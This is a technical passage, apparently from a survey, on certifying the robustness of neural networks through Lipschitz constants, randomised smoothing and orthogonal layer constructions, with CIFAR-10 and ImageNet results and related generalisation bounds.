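Bound propagation certifies a prediction without a Lipschitz constant. Its simplest form, interval propagation, starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer. The prediction of class i is certified if the lower limit of Fᵢ − Fⱼ is positive for every other class j.

Interval propagation bounds each unit separately, so it doesn't account for units depending on the same input. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) always returns 1. Interval propagation puts the first unit between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1, so it allows an output anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, which gives the same range. Linear bound propagation keeps limits that are linear functions of the input. Both units are on throughout this interval, so their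 limits are x + 1 and x, and subtracting them gives exactly 1. If a unit is on for some inputs in the range and off for others, the method has to enclose ReLU between two straight lines, and the resulting errors build up over the layers.

Leino and colleagues compared four certified methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. Wong and colleagues' method uses a linear relaxation of the network. BCP, by Lee and colleagues, combines propagated bounds with local Lipschitz constants. The last column gives the time to certify the whole test set.

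| Method | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.4 s |
| Linear relaxation | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 2,516 s |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 s |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.1% | not given | 64.2% | 36,846 s |

GloRo was faster and stronger than the two methods that propagate bounds. Each method trained its own network, so the table compares complete procedures, not just the tightness of the certificates. GloRo also used an activation function that sorts pairs of values, though it matched or beat both methods with ReLU.

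These figures are from 2021, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still ranks Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the best methods for Euclidean perturbations. Bound propagation does better when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Leino and colleagues note that the product bound is loose for that distance, but that methods designed for it have proved effective.

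### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any base classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent class. The base classifier needs no known Lipschitz constant and may even be discontinuous.

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the base classifier chooses class i after noise is added to x, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that Φ⁻¹(pᵢ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two such transformed scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. Brau and colleagues use this to derive the standard certified radius for smoothing as a margin divided by a constant:

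(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities.

This radius is exact for a straight decision boundary. If an input is at distance t from a boundary between two classes, noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(t/σ). The transformed scores are then t/σ and −t/σ, so the formula gives a radius of t.

In practice, p₁ and p₂ are unknown, so the program estimates them by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least about 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times the computation raises the largest possible radius by just over half. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a failure rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses.

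Randomised smoothing can certify much larger distances than Lipschitz methods. Delattre and Cao put the largest radii at about 3 for smoothing and about 0.5 for Lipschitz methods. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares smoothing with a Lipschitz certificate on networks that assign a class to every pixel. With an unconstrained base network, smoothing could beat the Lipschitz method using 120 forward passes. When both certificates used the same Lipschitz-bounded network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 passes to do better, and the Lipschitz certificate was over 2,000 times faster at equal robustness. Much of smoothing's advantage at 120 passes therefore came from the higher accuracy of the unconstrained network.

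Newer variants need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. Delattre and Cao give 10,000 to 100,000 samples as typical, so a tenfold speedup would still leave the equivalent of at least 1,000 forward passes per input, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate.

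### What a certificate leaves out

A Euclidean certificate guarantees a much smaller radius when distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. If each of d coordinates changes by a, the Euclidean length of the change is a√d. A Euclidean radius of r therefore guarantees a radius of only r/√d in the largest-coordinate distance. The factor √d is 28 for a 28 × 28 image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

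Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 thus becomes 0.036. Kolter and Wong had certified 0.1 in that distance for more than 94% of examples with the same network architecture. The Euclidean certificate is strong, however, against changes to a single pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius above 1 covers any change to one pixel of a grey image.

One can also compute L directly using the largest-coordinate distance for both inputs and scores. The certified radius is then margin/(2L), because a perturbation can lower the winning score by up to L times its size and raise a rival's score by the same amount.

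Distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by ten levels is a perturbation of length 2.17, about 15 times the standard radius of 36/255. A viewer would still recognise the same object, but the certificate does not cover the brightened image.

Text needs a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by counting edits, such as insertions and deletions. But a few edits can insert the word "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning, and a certificate covering them would guarantee that the prediction stays the same when it should change.

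A certificate also applies to wrong predictions. If a network labels a cat as a dog with a large lead over the other classes, the certificate guarantees that every image within the radius is also labelled a dog. The GloRo network in the table misclassified 23% of the unperturbed test images. Certified accuracy excludes such errors because the test set is labelled, but someone using the network on a new image sees only the prediction and its radius.

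## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo networks set no hard limit on the Lipschitz constant and rely on the loss to keep it small. A stricter approach gives every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product bound is at most 1 whatever the network learns. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2.

The product bound can also be exact in such a network. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It then preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². If every weight matrix is orthogonal and the activation function preserves the length of small changes, the Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices, so its norm is 1 at almost every input, which equals the product bound. No layer stretches one direction more than another, so the mismatch between layers that loosens the bound for ordinary networks cannot arise.

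### Penalties and normalisation

Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if all singular values equal 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with β and the step size both ½, turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. This is a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, called Björck orthogonalisation.

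Each training update on the classification loss moves the weight matrices away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few correcting steps. The matrices therefore end up close to orthogonal, but their norms have no strict limit.

Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators, divides each weight matrix by a power-iteration estimate of its spectral norm. The estimate can be slightly too low, which leaves the norm slightly above 1. Division shrinks every singular value by the same factor, so 2, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the singular directions of ten such layers align, the layers reduce a change along the second direction about a thousandfold. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but hardly responds to most changes in its input.

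Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, developed spectral capping, which lowers only the singular values above a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, an ideal cap would turn singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 1 and 0.5. Computing the singular values at every training step would be slow, so the method approximates the cap with polynomials of the weight matrix.

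### Orthogonal layers

In an exact construction, gradient descent adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a formula turns θ into a weight matrix W with norm at most 1. In most constructions, W can be computed once after training and stored.

One such formula is the Cayley transform, which Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter applied to convolutional networks in 2021. Let A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A. The weight matrix is

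W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are zero or imaginary, so I + A cannot have a zero eigenvalue. Transposing W reverses the sign of A and the order of the factors, which gives Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Since I − A and I + A commute, WᵀW = I.

For example, if θ has rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. Larger entries in A give larger rotations, but the angle never reaches 180 degrees. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out all reflections.

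For a convolution, the program applies the transform to each of the per-frequency matrices used in the Fourier method for singular values. The resulting kernel usually covers the whole image, so the network multiplies in the frequency domain instead of convolving directly. Each layer therefore needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential of A, which is also orthogonal, but computes only the first terms of the exponential's infinite series. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, warn that this truncation can push the Lipschitz constant above 1. They also found that layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), which uses an iterative matrix square root, lost orthogonality with a standard random initialisation.

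Their own block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer needs no iteration. It uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. Reversed vectors have eigenvalue −1, so every block reflector is one of the matrices that the Cayley transform misses. A single BRO layer can represent only symmetric orthogonal matrices, but several in sequence can represent others.

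### Almost-orthogonal layers

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) introduces AOL, a construction that only rescales the columns of θ. The layer divides column i by √Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = Σⱼ|gᵢⱼ| and gᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j.

The proof that the result has norm at most 1 takes two steps. For any vector z,

‖θz‖² = Σgᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ ≤ Σ|gᵢⱼ|(zᵢ² + zⱼ²)/2 = ΣDᵢzᵢ²,

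because |zᵢzⱼ| is never more than the average of zᵢ² and zⱼ². Setting zᵢ = xᵢ/√Dᵢ turns the left-hand side into ‖Wx‖² and the right-hand side into ‖x‖².

For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the inner products are 1, 1 and 2, so D₁ = 2 and D₂ = 3. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, so it meets the limit but shrinks one direction considerably. If the columns are perpendicular, Dᵢ is the squared length of column i, and rescaling gives perpendicular columns of unit length. *LipNeXt* reports that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

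AOL needs no matrix inverse, and after training a convolutional AOL layer runs as an ordinary convolution. AOL also works in many architectures. The 2022 tests included a network of nine fully connected layers and several kinds of convolutional network, and certified accuracy was comparable to that of earlier specialised designs.

### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

When a gradient passes back through a ReLU layer, it loses every component that belongs to a switched-off unit. If each layer removes half of the gradient's squared length this way, ten layers shrink the gradient by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32. Larger weights make up for this in ordinary networks, but they are ruled out when every weight matrix must have norm at most 1.

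The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, is a small example of the problem. Its product bound is 2. With both weight matrices limited to norm 1, one hidden ReLU layer can produce at most |x|/2, because the units for positive x and those for negative x share the limit. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in 2019 that, more generally, a ReLU network with the same limit on its weights must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

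Their alternative, GroupSort, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. As long as the order of the values stays the same, sorting is a fixed permutation, so it preserves the length of any change in its input. A GroupSort network can compute |x| with weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting in descending order gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 turn this into |x|.

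Most certified networks use the MaxMin activation function, which sorts coordinates in pairs. *LipNeXt* shows that sorting a pair is the same as rotating it by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. Its own activation function therefore takes the absolute values of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues caution that this result applies to the largest-coordinate distance and does not extend directly to Euclidean distance.

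### Layers that include the activation function

ReLU can keep the gradient's length if the construction treats the weights and the activation function together. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), by Alexandre Araujo and colleagues, computes

x − 2θD⁻¹ρ(θᵀx + b),

where ρ is ReLU and D is a diagonal matrix that can hold the same column sums as in AOL. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1.

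This residual layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, although the triangle inequality only gives a bound of 3. Its Jacobian is I − 2θD⁻¹Sθᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes between 0 and 1. The AOL inequality implies that the eigenvalues of θD⁻¹Sθᵀ lie between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its spectral norm is therefore at most 1. The earlier convex potential layer (CPL) divides by the squared spectral norm of θ instead of using D.

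Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded closed set. The limitation that Anil and colleagues found therefore concerns ReLU in plain sequential networks. According to Brau and colleagues, no comparable result is known for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers that score many classes.

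The sandwich layer, by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, meets the LipSDP condition by construction. In a simple form it computes

√2 Aᵀρ(√2 Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

A version of the Cayley transform produces suitable matrices A and B. Suppose the input changes by Δ, the hidden units' inputs by d = √2BΔ and their activations by e. The slope condition from LipSDP gives ‖e‖² ≤ e·d. The squared change in the output is then

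2‖e‖² − 2‖Bᵀe‖² ≤ 2√2(Bᵀe)·Δ − 2‖Bᵀe‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − √2Bᵀe‖²,

which is at most ‖Δ‖². A and B can each have norm 1, so the product bound for the same layer could be as high as 2. Brau and colleagues print the formula without the factors of √2, which for ReLU would halve the layer's largest possible constant.

*LipKernel* (2024) builds convolutional layers from a related condition. In tests on small networks, its layers were more accurate and more robust than AOL layers and a type of orthogonal layer, but slightly worse than sandwich layers.

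### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*LipNeXt* reports the highest certified accuracies in these comparisons at the usual radius of 36/255. Its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. Each update multiplies a weight matrix W by exp(Δ), which is orthogonal because Δᵀ = −Δ, so the product is orthogonal too. The optimiser computes only the first few terms of the exponential series, which is enough because the updates are small. Once per epoch, it corrects the accumulated error by moving each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

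*LipNeXt* also avoids convolutions. It proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may reverse its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

The table gives published results on CIFAR-10. LiResNet is a residual network trained with a penalty on power-iteration estimates of its layers' Lipschitz constants, and BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of BRO layers. The last two rows are for networks trained with additional images from a generative model.

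| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
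| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

GloRo certified 58.4% at the smallest of these radii in 2021. The best network trained without extra images has since certified about 15 points more, and training on generated images adds about another eight.

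Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The four million generated images used for BRONet amount to more than six doublings, yet they added only 7.7 points at radius 36/255. Either generated images help less than real ones, or each doubling helps less than the last.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy is much lower.

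| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
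| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

*LipNeXt* claims a gain of about three points at radius 36/255 over BRONet trained without extra images. Over BRONet trained with extra images, the gain is half a point, and LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. The gain of eight points at radius 1 is more substantial, although the network it beats is far smaller.

These radii are also small for ImageNet. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. A change of length 1 spread the same way alters each by about two thirds of a level.

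LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On eight H100 graphics processors, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, compared with 10.5 for the much smaller BRONet. Part of the speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, but Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on rounding errors throughout the calculation.

### How much the layer type matters

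The networks in the CIFAR-10 table differ in architecture and loss as well as layer type. Lai and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They put seven types of convolutional layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained each version with the same loss and the same generated images.

| Layer type | Convolutional layers in the backbone | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified, 36/255 |
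|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Penalty | 12 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2% | 78.3% |

The Cholesky layer makes a matrix orthogonal through a triangular factorisation, and the penalty comes from LiResNet. Certified accuracy differs by less than two points between the methods, but the Cayley layer scores 16 points higher in this comparison than in its original network. Most of the progress since 2021 therefore came from architecture, loss and data. The comparison is not quite equal, because Lai and colleagues had to use fewer layers for LOT, Cholesky and Cayley to stay within memory limits.

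The penalty and the exact constructions differed by at most 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with 10,000 test images. The main advantage of exact constructions in this test is therefore a dependable Lipschitz constant, provided the construction doesn't require truncating a series.

Lai and colleagues changed LiResNet one component at a time. On ImageNet, a new loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%, norm-preserving pooling raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO layer to 37.6%.

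### Transformers with enforced constants

Transformers need further changes because standard self-attention has no global constant. Newhouse and colleagues limited the length of the token vectors at the input and bounded their growth from layer to layer, which makes a local bound on attention possible. They also removed layer normalisation, divided GELU by its maximum slope of about 1.129, and replaced the residual sum x + block(x) with a weighted average,

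((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, so does the average, whereas the ordinary sum can double the constant at every layer.

In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon, a recent optimiser, gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than the more common AdamW. Each Muon weight update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η, and weight decay with strength λ shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη at each step. The spectral norm w of a weight matrix can therefore grow only until w = (1 − λη)w + η, which gives w = 1/λ. AdamW has no such limit on the spectral norm of its updates.

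A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2, where distance is the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector. A published baseline reached a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues note that its settings may not have been carefully tuned.

The method did not scale well to a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

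| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms limited to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful, but it is a poor guide to the network's typical behaviour. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The limits on the weights also kept training stable without layer normalisation, while the same architecture diverged without them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

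### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

Certified networks classify unperturbed images less accurately than ordinary networks do. An ordinary ResNet50 with about 25 million parameters labels about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. The best LipNeXt model in the table reaches 57% with two billion parameters.

Louis Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that the constraint itself does not limit accuracy, because networks with constant 1 can represent any decision boundary. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a constant of 1 without changing any prediction or certified radius. In a plain ReLU network, one can do this layer by layer, dividing each weight matrix by its norm and rescaling the biases to match.

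On this view, the loss function determines the trade-off between accuracy and larger margins. Suppose a two-class network with Lipschitz constant 1 is trained with cross-entropy and achieves a margin of 0.5 on some image. The loss on that image is 0.47, so training still strongly favours increasing its margin, perhaps by reducing the margin on another image. If the loss first divides the scores by a temperature of 0.05, the effective margin is 10 and the loss is only 0.00005. Training can then focus on images that are still misclassified.

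The ImageNet results partly support this argument. *LipNeXt* trained the same two-billion-parameter architecture for two target radii. Changing the target alone lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 16 points, from 57.0% for the smaller radius to 41.0% for the larger. AOL shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, with the lowest accuracy on unperturbed images in the table but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without extra images.

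Even when a good set of weights exists, training may not find it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that fitting the training data generally seems to be harder for such networks than generalising from it. Lai and colleagues try to explain this with a lower bound on the training loss that depends on the network's Lipschitz constant. But when the constant and the margin scale are both 1, the bound subtracts at least twice the average length of the inputs from the error rate. CIFAR-10 images have lengths of roughly 28, so the bound is negative and therefore vacuous.

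Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss is still useful in practice. It reduces the weight of examples that already have a large margin, so the other examples have more influence on training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with cross-entropy.

By 2026, network size was no longer the only limit on certified accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on unperturbed images but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. *LipNeXt* attributes the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and training with generated images allowed the larger networks to improve again. Size still limited performance on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, where making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

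### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data smoothly requires many parameters. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

√(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough for a network to fit n labels, but its Lipschitz constant is then of order √d, where d is the input dimension. Reducing the constant to order 1 requires about nd parameters.

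The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise that cannot be predicted from the inputs, and that the average squared training error is below the noise variance by a fixed amount. The parameters must have bounded size, and the function must change in a controlled way as the parameters change. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average value on most inputs. Points spread evenly over the unit sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of distributions that have it.

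The proof compares the chance that one function fits the noise with the number of functions available. In outline:

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data. Its values deviate from their mean by only about L/√d, so it can match random noise on n examples only with a probability of about exp(−c·nd/L²), where c is a constant.
2. A class with p parameters can be approximated by a finite list of roughly exp(p) functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
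3. If p is much smaller than nd/L², even the whole list is unlikely to contain a function that fits the noise. Fitting it therefore requires L to be at least of order √(nd/p).

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The formula gives 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters and 1.5 for one with 68 million, the size of BRONet. These figures apply to inputs of length about 1. CIFAR-10 images measured in pixel values are about 28 times as long, which lowers the figures to about 2 and 0.05. Unless the omitted constants are large, the law allows a network of BRONet's size to have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

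The law is also hard to apply to real images. CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise, and the theorem does not cover a network that stops fitting at the noise level. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so the relevant dimension may be much smaller than the number of pixel values. Delattre and Cao cite the law to support the claim that Lipschitz networks need more data or parameters than ordinary ones. It supports the claim about parameters but not the one about data, because more noisy data raises the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant when the number of parameters is fixed.

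Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. In 2024, Santanu Das, Jatin Batra and Piyush Srivastava extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. In 2023, Yihan Wu, Heng Huang and Hongyang Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any data distribution in a bounded region. This bound is much weaker because it lacks the factor √d. For CIFAR-10 and 68 million parameters, it is about 0.03 even before the conversion to pixel values.

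## Generalisation bounds from Lipschitz constants

If a network's loss changes slowly with its input, the loss on a new example cannot be much higher than on a nearby training example with the same label. This bounds the generalisation gap, but the bound is loose in high dimensions, where new examples are rarely near any training example. Sharper bounds also use the network's structure and the limited size of its weights.

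### Moving the sample onto the distribution

Suppose that the loss, as a function of the example, has Lipschitz constant K. The Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true distribution is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other. Moving probability over a distance t changes its contribution to the average loss by at most K · t per unit of probability, so

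generalisation gap ≤ K · (Wasserstein distance).

Like the bound for numerical integration, this bound covers functions chosen after seeing the sample. For classification, the distance between two examples must also include any difference in their labels.

For n independent points spread over a d-dimensional region of diameter about 1, the Wasserstein distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) when d is above 2. With 50,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.58 for d = 20 and 0.996 for d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. Halving the distance takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, which is about a million times as many for d = 20. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension replaces d, but even 20 dimensions are too many for a useful bound unless K is small.

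The exponent −1/d is unavoidable for the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training point. Then g has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals zero at every training point, but its average on new data is the average distance to the nearest training point, which is also of order n to the power −1/d. But computing g requires storing every training input, and a network with small weights may be unable to approximate it.

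### Algorithmic robustness

In 2010, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proposed a related argument that divides the space of examples into cells. They call a learning algorithm robust if, whenever a training example and another example fall into the same cell, their losses under the trained model differ by at most ε. If there are N cells and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

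generalisation gap ≤ ε + √((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The second term accounts for the difference between the share of training examples in each cell and the cell's true probability. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K, ε is K times the diameter of a cell, so smaller cells lower the first term and raise the second. Cutting each side of a unit cube in half, with separate cells for two classes, gives 2,048 cells in ten dimensions and about 2.1 million in twenty. With 50,000 examples, and leaving out the part with δ, the second term is about 0.24 in ten dimensions and 7.6 in twenty.

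The condition applies only to cells that contain training examples, so local Lipschitz constants are enough. If every training example has a certified radius larger than the diameter of its cell, all examples with the same label in that cell receive the same prediction, and ε is 0 for the error rate. But cubes of diameter 36/255 in 3,072 dimensions have sides of about 0.0025, and covering the space of CIFAR-10 images takes about 393^3072 cubes, so the theorem can give a vacuous bound even for a network with a certificate for every training image.

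### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with probability ½ each. The complexity of a class on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

the expected value of the largest (1/n) · Σσᵢg(xᵢ) over all g in the class.

The Rademacher complexity of a single fixed function is zero because the random signs cancel on average. It is 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of 1 and −1 on the sample.

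Luo and colleagues give the standard theorem that connects this quantity to the gap. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

generalisation gap ≤ 2 · (Rademacher complexity of the losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample from the same distribution. Swapping an example with its counterpart reverses the sign of their difference without changing any probabilities, so the proof can multiply each difference by a random sign. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity term.

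Linear functions show how much it helps to restrict the class. Take all functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M, on inputs of length at most B. The best w for given signs points along Σσᵢxᵢ, so the complexity is the expected length of that sum multiplied by M/n. The cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, leaving at most nB². The complexity is therefore at most

MB/√n,

whatever the dimension. For M = B = 1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.0045. Every function in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the factor for all functions with that constant was 0.996 in 3,072 dimensions.

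A generalisation bound needs to shrink as the number of training examples n grows to be informative. Luo and colleagues use a different calculation and conclude that the generalisation gap is at most of order K, the Lipschitz constant of the model. Their full bound is √2 · K · max‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute input values. It does not shrink with n because their derivation replaces each random term by its absolute value, so positive and negative terms no longer cancel. For K = 1 and CIFAR-10 images with an average pixel value of one half, the bound is about 2,200, but the gap can never exceed 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1.

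A Lipschitz constant bounds the generalisation gap without any learning theory. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K on a region of diameter D, it varies by at most KD there, so the gap between training and test loss is at most KD even after training on a single example. A useful bound must show how the gap shrinks as the training set grows.

### Covering a network layer by layer

A finite list of functions can approximate an infinite class of networks. The covering number at resolution ε is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them on the sample. For a finite list of N functions with values between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity on n examples is at most √(2 ln N/n). This bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so it can be small even when the covering number is large. For a million functions and 50,000 examples, it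 is 0.024.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used covering numbers to prove the best-known generalisation bound of this type. Let W₁, …, Wₖ be the weight matrices of a network whose activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1 and map zero to zero, and let V₁, …, Vₖ be reference matrices chosen before seeing the data. For each layer, define

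rᵢ = (sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Vᵢ) / ‖Wᵢ‖.

Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit, and the sum of the row lengths is called the (2,1)-norm of the transposed matrix. The spectral complexity of the network is

R = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖ · (Σrᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2).

The first part is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. The second corrects for how far the weights are from the reference matrices. The reference matrices can be zero, the initial weights or, for a residual network, the identity.

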